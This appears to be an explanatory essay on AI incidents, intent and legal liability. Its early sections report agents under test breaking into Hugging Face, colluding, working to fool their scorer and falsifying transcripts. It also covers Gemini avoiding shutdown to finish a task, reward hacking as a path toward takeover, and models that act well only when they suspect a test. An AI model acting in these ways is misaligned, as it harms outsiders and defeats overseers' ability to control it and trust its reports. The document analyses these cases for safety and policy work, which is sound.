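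One commenter objects that the Google DeepMind study explains away the worrying part. Avoiding shutdown is useful for almost any task, so a capable system may conclude that it should avoid shutdown whatever its goal. A clear instruction may override that reasoning without removing it, and nobody can write an instruction for every harmful shortcut. One of the study's two researchers replied that avoiding shutdown because it would interrupt the current task is different from having learned to preserve oneself in general. The results fit the task-based explanation, so he no longer considers the experiment evidence of general self-preservation. The commenter sees no sharp difference between the two, and a reader of Palisade's first report likewise expects the task-based behavior to develop gradually into general self-preservation.

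The last row of the table is in effect an intention test, because the resistance disappears when completion of the task is assured. This suggests that Gemini avoided shutdown in order to finish the maths. Ward and colleagues count necessary means as intended, and one of their examples is a robot that resists being switched off so that it can fetch coffee. The study is therefore good evidence against survival as an end in itself in this setting, but not against intentional resistance. It provides little evidence about longer tasks in which nobody has stated which instruction comes first.

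### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spend six days on its premises examining what happened. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports their findings.

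The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and bring back a secret string as proof. The instructions ruled out any other route. But the benchmark's developers estimate that 30–40% of the targets can't be broken into that way, which they had not intended. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat.

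OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to generate the secret string for any task. They did not simply submit it, because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI had apparently not implemented that check, so the string alone would probably have passed.

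The agents therefore looked for a way to fool the scorer. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, and about 700 agents took part. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the scorer worked, more than stealing answers. Some agents deliberately risked failing their own task to gather information for the others.

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and the investigators conclude that the agents also recognised it as unethical. Of 533 agents that had been active in the shared channel for some hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in. Readers of the report on LessWrong pointed out that at least one agent declined, reasoning that the activity was malicious.

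The agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained false entries, though all those the investigators found were small, obvious trials. In the cases they saw, agents that reasoned about altering transcripts were thinking about the automated scorer, not people. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the investigation, writes that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. In one of the most serious cases, an agent submitted a malicious software change with a misleading description.

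The investigators had most of the relevant records but couldn't reproduce the event, because about 95% of the agents ran on an internal model that OpenAI had since deactivated, encrypted and closed to its own researchers. These measures made the model safer to keep, but they prevented the investigators from running it again with one condition changed.

There was also far too much text for three people to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5% of the agents. They found that it often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent's conduct was malicious.

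OpenAI set the dates and could remove non-public information. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, which left out how training had produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. Some LessWrong readers concluded that the inquiry was not truly independent, and one wanted investigators to have access and editorial freedom similar to the NTSB's. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that they were wary of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders, but they stand by their findings. Their account is much stronger evidence of what the agents did than of why they did it.

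### Why this case fits both descriptions

From OpenAI's perspective, the break-in looks like an unintended failure, since nobody there wanted it. Many tasks were impossible, the isolation failed, and OpenAI had deliberately switched off filters for GPT-5.6 Sol that would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. An ordinary safety analysis would cover each of these problems.

From Hugging Face's side, the incident looks like an attack because hundreds of agents coordinated, divided the work and found ways around obstacles. A defender needs the same protection against that behaviour as against human hackers, whatever OpenAI intended.

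The formal definitions separate intended results from side effects, though they don't cleanly divide failures from threats. If they apply to these agents, the unauthorised access was intended, because it was a means of learning about the scorer. The harm to Hugging Face looks more like a side effect. One direct test would be to give the same agents a full description of the scorer and check whether the attack stopped. Another would be to replace the impossible tasks with possible ones. Nobody outside OpenAI can run either test, because the main model is sealed.

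On that reading, the agents knowingly used the intrusion as a means to an end, which makes it an intentional threat. Ordinary defects also helped cause it. Investigators should record both the intent and the defects, because recording only one would leave some of the causes uncorrected.

### Does an AI system really intend anything?

Some researchers describe AI systems as having intentions in order to predict their behaviour. Ward and colleagues consider such descriptions more appropriate when a system can be modelled more accurately as choosing whatever best serves a goal, which requires no claim about consciousness. For example, someone who describes Gemini as trying to finish its maths will correctly predict that it accepts shutdown afterwards.

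Others consider such language a misleading metaphor. In 2022, the computer scientist Murray Shanahan warned against using words such as "believes", "knows" and "intends" for language models, and many researchers write only that a system acts "as if" it had a goal. The shutdown study supports their caution, because Gemini did not resist being wiped, although anyone who took talk of a survival instinct literally would have expected it to.

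METR comes closer to taking the words literally. Its *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) attributes reward hacking in its tests to misalignment, because the models "are aware" that the cheating goes against users' intentions and cheat anyway. METR's evidence came from monitoring the models' written reasoning, which can omit factors that influenced their actions or include ones that didn't. But many of the July agents wrote that an action was out of scope and then took it, which is hard to describe as a misunderstanding of the instructions.

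Cotra, one of the three investigators, calls the incident a major warning shot in a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence. A reader of the copy on the Effective Altruism Forum suggests a simpler explanation, that the system tries very hard to complete its task and that communicating or hiding information helps it do so. This may well be right, but "trying very hard" still describes the system in terms of intention. The reader disputes what the agents were aiming at without settling whether they had an aim.

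An investigator does not need to settle whether an AI agent really has aims. Assuming an aim in order to predict the agent's behavior is enough to design a test, provided the aim is specific enough for the prediction to be wrong. "The agent will stop once it knows how the scorer works" could be shown false by a test, whereas "the agent wants power" is compatible with almost any behavior.

### Can a defect become a threat?

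Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. According to Forbes Australia, he worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to exploit the grading. He had already warned of such a risk in a 2023 talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, which he introduced as "a little bit on the crazier end".

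One version of the argument starts from reward hacking, which training strengthens whenever dishonest answers can fool the grader. More capable models find better ways to fool it, and eventually the most reliable way to get a high score may be to control the grader, the records or the people who could correct the model. A badly chosen objective would then have produced a system that works against people.

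A simple calculation shows why punishing the cheating that gets caught may not be enough. Suppose success earns 1 point, cheating that goes unnoticed earns the same, and detected cheating costs 1 point. If the chance of detection is q, cheating earns on average

(1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q

An honest attempt that succeeds with probability p has an expected score of p, so cheating scores higher on average whenever q, the probability of detection, is below (1 − p)/2. For a task that honest work solves 70% of the time, honesty scores higher if the detection rate is above 15%. For an impossible task, p is zero and the threshold rises to 50%. If a model learns to hide its cheating better, q falls, and cheating can again score higher even if the penalty stays the same.

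This calculation doesn't establish that takeover is likely. Cotra made a related case in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, which assumes that companies race ahead and take only the most basic precautions against a takeover. She adopted those assumptions as a starting point for discussion, not because she believed them. Her conclusion is weaker if companies do more to prevent a takeover.

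Feedback can teach a model honesty only where the grader recognises dishonesty. A commenter on *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem* argued that if a model can learn from feedback that a correct maths answer is good, it can learn in the same way that flagrant lying and cheating are bad. The commenter regarded the dishonesty of OpenAI's o3 as a minor training problem that companies would soon correct. Rabanser and colleagues provide some support for this, having found that recent models broke fewer rules in customer-service tests, but the break-in shows that the correction was at best incomplete.

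A stronger reply is that gaming a test is very different from seeking lasting control over people. The agents' known activity served their tests. It fell on 12 July as many of their runs ended and the attack produced little of use against the scorer. The investigators found no plan for anything beyond the tests. But some agents sacrificed their own scores to help others, so they were not just maximising their own reward. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain why they did this.

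The evidence so far supports the early steps of the argument, that training can produce models that game their grading and that a large group of them can harm outsiders while doing so. The last step, that such models would go on to seize control, is still a forecast. But the early steps are serious enough for a company to treat a model that persistently games its tests as a possible threat, not just an inaccurate product.

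### When the model suspects a test

Experiments are harder to interpret when a model recognises them as experiments. In the shutdown study, among runs in which Gemini did not comply, its reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 33% of those without an advance instruction and 89% of those with one. Some apparent resistance may therefore have been an attempt to solve a puzzle, and a model that complied in an experiment might not comply in a situation it took to be real.

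A model that recognises a test can also make a good result almost worthless. Suppose, using invented numbers, that investigators see a 10% chance that a model has a harmful aim, and that their test would expose such an aim 90% of the time if the model suspected nothing. A harmless model always passes. After a pass, the chance of a harmful aim falls to

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%

Now suppose that a model with a harmful aim recognises the test 90% of the time and then always behaves well. It passes with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.91, and the chance after a pass is

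(0.1 × 0.91) / (0.1 × 0.91 + 0.9) ≈ 9.2%

If a model's reasoning raises the possibility that it is being tested, investigators may, at worst, learn almost nothing from the test. But the model may dismiss that possibility or behave the same either way. Investigators can compare runs in which the reasoning mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't, and check both against records from real use. This comparison is limited because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

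The problem also affects investigations after a harm, because a model may behave differently in a reconstruction than it did during the event. Investigators should therefore give more weight to records made at the time than to the model's good behaviour afterwards. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate.

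### Different causes, different remedies

An intentional threat differs from a fault because the people behind it adapt to repairs. If the refund agent misreads the courier's new data format, the shop can correct the format, test the agent on fresh claims and expect the improvement to last. If fraudsters are exploiting a phrase, they will look for another once the shop blocks it, so the shop also needs to link their accounts, check identities and keep watching for new methods. The shop should tell its staff about a fault openly, but publishing the details of a fraud before fixing the weakness would help other fraudsters.

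An AI system with a harmful aim of its own may combine the difficulties of unintended failure and intentional threats. Retraining can remove the behaviour people have noticed while leaving, or even rewarding, better-hidden versions. In Google's experiment with pressure on written reasoning, for instance, the model mentioned its shortcuts less while taking more of them. Developers should therefore keep some checks out of training, use monitors that don't share the suspect model's weaknesses, and limit the model's access so that a bad decision can do little damage.

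OpenAI says it has monitored its agents' reasoning, tools and actions much more closely since the break-in, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That may catch the next attempt sooner. But researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable, Axios reports in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Developers should also remove the reasons for cheating. A test should not contain impossible tasks by mistake, and an agent that correctly reports a task as impossible should get credit.

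The refund shop may have to act before it knows which explanation is right. It can start with safeguards that work whatever the cause, such as a daily payment limit enforced by separate software, a one-day delay on payments and a log that the agent can't edit. It can then resume small payments while it investigates. It should raise the limits only after it can reproduce the wrongful refunds, can stop them by changing the condition it believes caused them, and has monitored the accounts without seeing anyone try a new approach.

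## Legal responsibility and reporting when the cause is unclear

A person may have to sue over harm from an AI system before anyone knows why the system failed. Suppose a company sells a home heater with AI software that learns when to turn the heater on and how hot to run it. The heater overheats and starts a fire that burns its owner, Marta, and wrecks her kitchen. The company's engineers can't explain why the software set the temperature so high.

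### What an injured person has to prove

To win compensation, a claimant must usually show that somebody was at fault or that a product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the fault or defect caused the damage. Fault usually means a failure to take reasonable care. Under strict liability she doesn't have to prove carelessness, but in a claim about a product she normally still has to prove a defect.

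Opacity can prevent a victim from proving each part. To prove fault, Marta needs to know what the company tested and which warnings it ignored, but the company holds those records. A defect is hard to prove because nobody can inspect a learned model the way an engineer inspects a cracked valve, and the heater may behave normally when an expert tries it. Even if she proves a defect, the fire may have started in the wall socket. Her burns are easy to prove, but some people never learn that a machine contributed to their harm. In Kimberlee Williams's case, according to the ACLU, the police did not tell the court that they had relied on face recognition.

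### Does a black box defeat intent and causation?

Bathaee (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*, argues that two of the most common tests in American law, intent and causation, may stop working for AI because both depend on evidence about people. A court can question a human trader or read her emails, but a black-box system can't explain its decisions, and its builders may have been unable to predict them.

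| Test | What a court asks | How a black box may defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Effect intent | Did the defendant mean to cause the forbidden result, such as a manipulated share price? | The operator may not know in advance what the system will do |
| Basis intent | Did the defendant have a lawful reason for the decision? | Nobody can state the system's reasons |
| Gatekeeping intent | Did the government mean to discriminate? If not, some constitutional claims fail at the start | The system leaves no evidence of anyone's intent |
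| Conduct-regulating causation | Could the defendant reasonably have foreseen the harm? | The system's creators can't predict its effects |
| Conduct-nexus causation | Is there a minimum connection between the unlawful conduct and the injury? | Nobody can show how the system weighed the information |

Bathaee proposes a sliding scale that depends on how independently an AI system acts. If the system only assists a person, courts should concentrate on what that person intended and could foresee. If it acts alone, claimants should have less to prove, and courts should give more weight to how well its makers constrained and monitored it. He rejects compulsory transparency because he thinks it could ban useful kinds of AI and burden new companies. He also rejects strict liability, because he thinks people can't take precautions against effects they can't predict, and small firms might leave the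 field.

The argument about foreseeability is the weakest part. Courts normally ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the type of harm, not the exact output. Bathaee himself quotes a textbook that requires only that the defendant could foresee "the kind of harm that was actually suffered". In the Tempe crash, for example, it would be enough that Uber knew pedestrians might cross in front of its test cars. Northeastern University's *Who is at fault* (2021) describes work by the law professor Woodrow Hartzog and colleagues, who identified four foreseeable points of failure in such systems, including developers not telling buyers how the system might fail to recognise real objects.

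Selbst, Venkatasubramanian and Kumar (2024) answer the black-box argument more broadly in *Deconstructing Design Decisions*, pointing out that people chose the system's inputs and outputs and that judges can examine those choices. Courts already do so in product liability cases, where they consider how else a company could have designed the product. But Selbst and colleagues admit that judges often don't examine design choices. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin court allowed judges to use a proprietary risk score in sentencing as long as it was not the deciding factor, and showed no interest in testing the tool.

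In *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Become a "Black Hole" for Human Agency*, Kim (2023) argues that the main difficulty is that many people's conduct lies between the first design decision and the injury. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) agree that causation is widely distributed. They warn that calling a system "autonomous" draws attention away from human decisions, such as which permissions to give an agent.

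Bathaee's argument is stronger for claims that require proof of intent, though opacity isn't always why those claims fail. Researchers proved that the hospital algorithm disadvantaged Black patients, but they did not find that anyone had meant it to. Full transparency might only have confirmed that no one had, in which case a claim that required discriminatory intent would still have failed.

His objection to strict liability is weak where he assumes that people can only take precautions against mistakes they predict, because the refund shop's $100 limit caps the loss even from mistakes nobody foresaw. His concern for small firms is more persuasive, since a large award could bankrupt a start-up but not its bigger competitor.

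### The EU directive and Marta's claim

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), imposes strict liability and makes a defect easier to prove. It covers products first placed on the EU market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive that it replaces. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the new rules into national law. If a state is late, an injured person generally can't enforce the directive directly against a private company, so Marta should first check what her country has passed.

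The directive counts software as a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. If Marta's country has passed the rules into law and her heater went on sale in January 2027, she can therefore claim compensation whether the fault lies in the heating element or the learned model.

She can recover losses from her burns, from psychological harm that a doctor would recognise, and from the damage to her kitchen. If the fire destroyed a computer with her family photographs on it, she can also recover for the lost data. She cannot recover the price of the heater or the loss of a laptop she used only for work.

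Marta must next decide whom to sue. The heater's manufacturer is liable, and so is the developer of a defective model that the manufacturer built into the heater. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can sue the importer. When several companies are liable for the same damage, she can claim all of it from one of them and leave that company to recover a share from the others. This resolves much of the difficulty Kim describes, because the victim doesn't have to divide the blame among them.

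A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people could reasonably be expected to use it, and how any ability to keep learning after the sale affects it. Marta still has the burden of proof, but if she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as a fire officer's report that traces the fire to the heater, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence and present it in an understandable form. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.

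The directive then lets a court presume some of what Marta can't prove.

| What Marta establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence | The heater was defective |
| The heater broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The heater was defective |
| An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage | The heater was defective |
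| The heater was defective, and such defects typically cause fires | The defect caused the fire |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last row matters most for opaque systems. In *AI's "Black Box" Problem*, Chesterman observes that a court order can overcome secrecy and an expert can overcome complexity, but some systems are opaque by nature and may need another solution. The directive addresses this by letting the court decide without a full explanation.

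Marta still has to show that a defect or causal link is likely, and she may be able to do so without opening the model. Suppose the company's records show two fires a year per 100,000 heaters before a software update and eight afterwards. If nothing else changed, the update accounts for six of every eight later fires:

Share of fires due to the update = (8 − 2) / 8 = 75%

The calculation can't show which fires those were, and it would be misleading if the update came out just before a cold winter. But it is relevant evidence even if no engineer can trace the fault through the model's weights.

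The company can rebut any of these presumptions, for instance by proving that the socket was already burning. It also has a defence if the defect probably arose after the sale, unless the cause was a software update within its control. Another defence is that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. This depends on whether anyone could have discovered it, so this defence should fail if the company never looked for it. If a hacker helped cause the fire, the company still owes Marta the full amount. Her own carelessness could reduce that amount, but no contract term can take away her right to compensation.

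### Harm outside the directive

The directive does not cover purely financial loss, so a customer can't use it when the shop's agent wrongly refuses a refund. That customer may have a simpler claim under the contract of sale. The lamp arrived broken and the policy promised a refund, so the shop owes the money regardless of why the agent refused it.

If an AI system wrongly denies someone a loan, that person has no contract to rely on and may have to prove fault or discrimination under national law. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove in such cases, but Medsker and Virmani report that it has withdrawn the proposal. Many people harmed by a bad decision rather than an injury therefore still bear the old burden of proof.

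### California's suit against OpenAI

The United States has no equivalent general law. Tschider's *Humans Outside the Loop* finds that people harmed by unsafe AI products have very few legal options, even though humans make choices at every step of building those products. State governments have begun to bring their own cases.

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over a break-in at Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state relies on its laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. A public nuisance interferes with rights that a community shares. The state seeks court orders changing OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from those practices, and penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants. If a court counted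 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total at most $400,000, so the orders may matter more than the penalties.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that the company ignored or missed earlier signs that agents had escaped. Bathaee treats unpredictability as a reason foreseeability can't be proved. The state instead argues that OpenAI knew its models "do not behave predictably" and should have contained them better, a theory that doesn't require anyone to explain why a particular agent joined the attack.

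These are allegations, and they differ in how much other evidence supports them.

| Statement | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI acknowledges it, and outside investigators documented it |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | The state says OpenAI admitted this to its investigators |
| OpenAI disclosed only 27 of those incidents publicly | The state alleges it |
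| The attack was foreseeable | The state alleges it, and a court would have to decide |
| OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards | The state alleges it, and a court would have to decide |

In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman said the suit singles the company out over a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards. The state says the company refused to give it details of all the incidents. If so, evidence is missing partly because OpenAI withheld it, and not only because its models are complex.

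Intent remains an obstacle in computer-crime law because the main federal hacking statute requires proof that somebody intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. Fischer and Presta (2026) conclude in *AI Goes Off Script* that it is hard to identify a responsible party when AI systems act by themselves. An agent may meet a formal definition of intent even if nobody at the company intended the break-in.

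Other states are suing over harm to users. Boone counts at least eight that had already sued OpenAI over its chatbot. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), Florida's suit of June 2026 includes claims for negligence and strict liability. The Florida Attorney General also wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. A state can win a case about business practices without proving what caused one person's injury, but a family such as Adam Raine's, which blames a chatbot for one death, has to prove that the chatbot caused it.

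### Who must report an incident

A lawsuit can force a company to disclose evidence, but only after someone knows there is something to sue over. Reporting laws are meant to reveal incidents sooner. The main reporting laws apply to companies that develop the most advanced models.

| Law | What they must report | Deadline | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | Duty since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
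| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 | Essentially the same incidents as in California | 72 hours | From the beginning of 2027 |

The EU AI Act also requires reporting for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, but Medsker and Virmani write that a package of amendments has delayed meaningful enforcement of the Act until 2027–2028. The refund shop, which only deploys a model, has no duty under any of the laws in the table, but privacy law may require it to report a leak of customers' addresses.

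California officials said that even the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026. The state sued over the incident two months later. A reporting law can define incidents narrowly while other laws cover the same conduct, but in this case California did not require anyone to report the event that most needed investigation.

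OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office. Fischer and Presta report that the office judged the disclosure insufficient and began investigating. It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report, since the Act's definition of a serious incident centres on death or injury, disrupted infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights and serious damage to property. The Commission says cybersecurity breaches count, but its guidance isn't binding.

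Voluntary disclosure has been slow. OpenAI waited a month after discovering that its agent had breached a statistics portal of Australia's Medicare system, and then emailed a general public inbox. It later apologised for its handling of the breach. Google waited nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

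GovAI also points out that the EU does not require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with one another. Its brief recommends that reporting laws cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) likewise includes events that could have caused harm but didn't. GovAI also wants rules on which data developers must preserve, better ways to trace an agent to its operator, independent investigations of serious cases, and checks that developers have fixed the problem.

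Its most debatable proposal is to pilot safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection for reporting early and candidly. A company that expects its report to become evidence against it has a reason to write as little as possible. But broad protection could shield a careless company from claims by the people it hurt. A reasonable compromise would reduce penalties for companies that report promptly, while leaving victims' claims and the underlying records unaffected. Aviation and transport investigations work similarly. The NTSB looks for causes, while courts decide who should pay.

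### What incident databases can show

Much of the public record comes from volunteers and researchers rather than regulators. The AI Incident Database collects news stories and official reports about harm and near harm from AI. Its editors want it to help companies avoid repeating one another's mistakes, as accident records do in aviation. The refund shop could search it for ways that other customer-service agents have failed and add them to its own analysis.

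Like other collections that don't record how much systems are used, the database can show what kinds of failure occur but not their rates. It also misses incidents that the press never reported, and it mixes malfunctions with misuse. In September 2026, its front page included both a medical transcription tool's false addition of drug use to a patient's record and police officers' use of licence-plate readers to track romantic partners.

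Growth in the total is hard to interpret for the same reasons. A review by Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, some of whom edit the database, covered more than 750 incidents, and by July 2026 the database held 1,597 records. If journalists went from covering 5% of incidents to covering 10%, the count would double without any increase in harm. Figures for past years also change because editors keep adding old cases, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025).

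The method of collection also greatly affects how many incidents are recorded. In 2025 the database held 1,140 incidents, while a mostly automated tracker run by the OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries, was adding about 330 reports a month, according to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) describes calls for a US national database to which companies could report directly. That would capture some incidents that journalists miss, but calculating a rate would still require figures on how much AI is used.

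### Four incidents out of 307

Publicly traded companies in the United States must disclose important risks and events to investors in their filings. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, checked whether AI incidents appear in those filings. They started with 1,389 incidents from the AI Incident Database dated 2019 to 2026 and could match 307 to 21 listed companies. For each matched incident, they searched the company's annual, quarterly and current reports from the 12 months after it.

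| Strongest disclosure they found | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The specific incident | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a related lawsuit, investigation or other legal consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about that kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The general language covered both the technology and the type of harm involved in 84 of the 278 cases, and only one or the other in the rest. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025) analyzed more than 30,000 filings and found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, though many of the statements were generic.

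The incidents that appeared in filings tended to be costly or to lead to legal proceedings. They included losses of about $304 million at the property company Zillow and $478 million at General Motors' self-driving unit, Cruise. Severity of harm had no clear effect on whether an incident appeared in filings, but the first two rows contain only seven incidents, so the study had little chance of detecting such an effect.

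The main result holds up well within the sample. When the researchers changed the search period, the matching rules or the companies included, between 92.5% and 99% of incidents still had neither a specific disclosure nor a related legal one. They also read every relevant filing for 40 of the incidents in the last two rows and found nothing they had missed, although 40 clean checks can't rule out a miss rate of up to about 7%.

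The sample is less representative than its size suggests. Alphabet and Meta account for 167 of the 307 incidents, and the study leaves out private companies and incidents the press didn't cover. It also did not search press releases or company blogs outside the filings, so a company may have discussed an incident openly elsewhere.

The study also does not show that any of the 21 companies broke the law by leaving an incident out. Securities law generally requires companies to disclose information that a reasonable investor would consider important, and even a severe injury to one person may barely affect a large company's finances. The United States has a specific rule for reporting material cyberattacks, but it had no comparable rule for AI incidents during the period studied.
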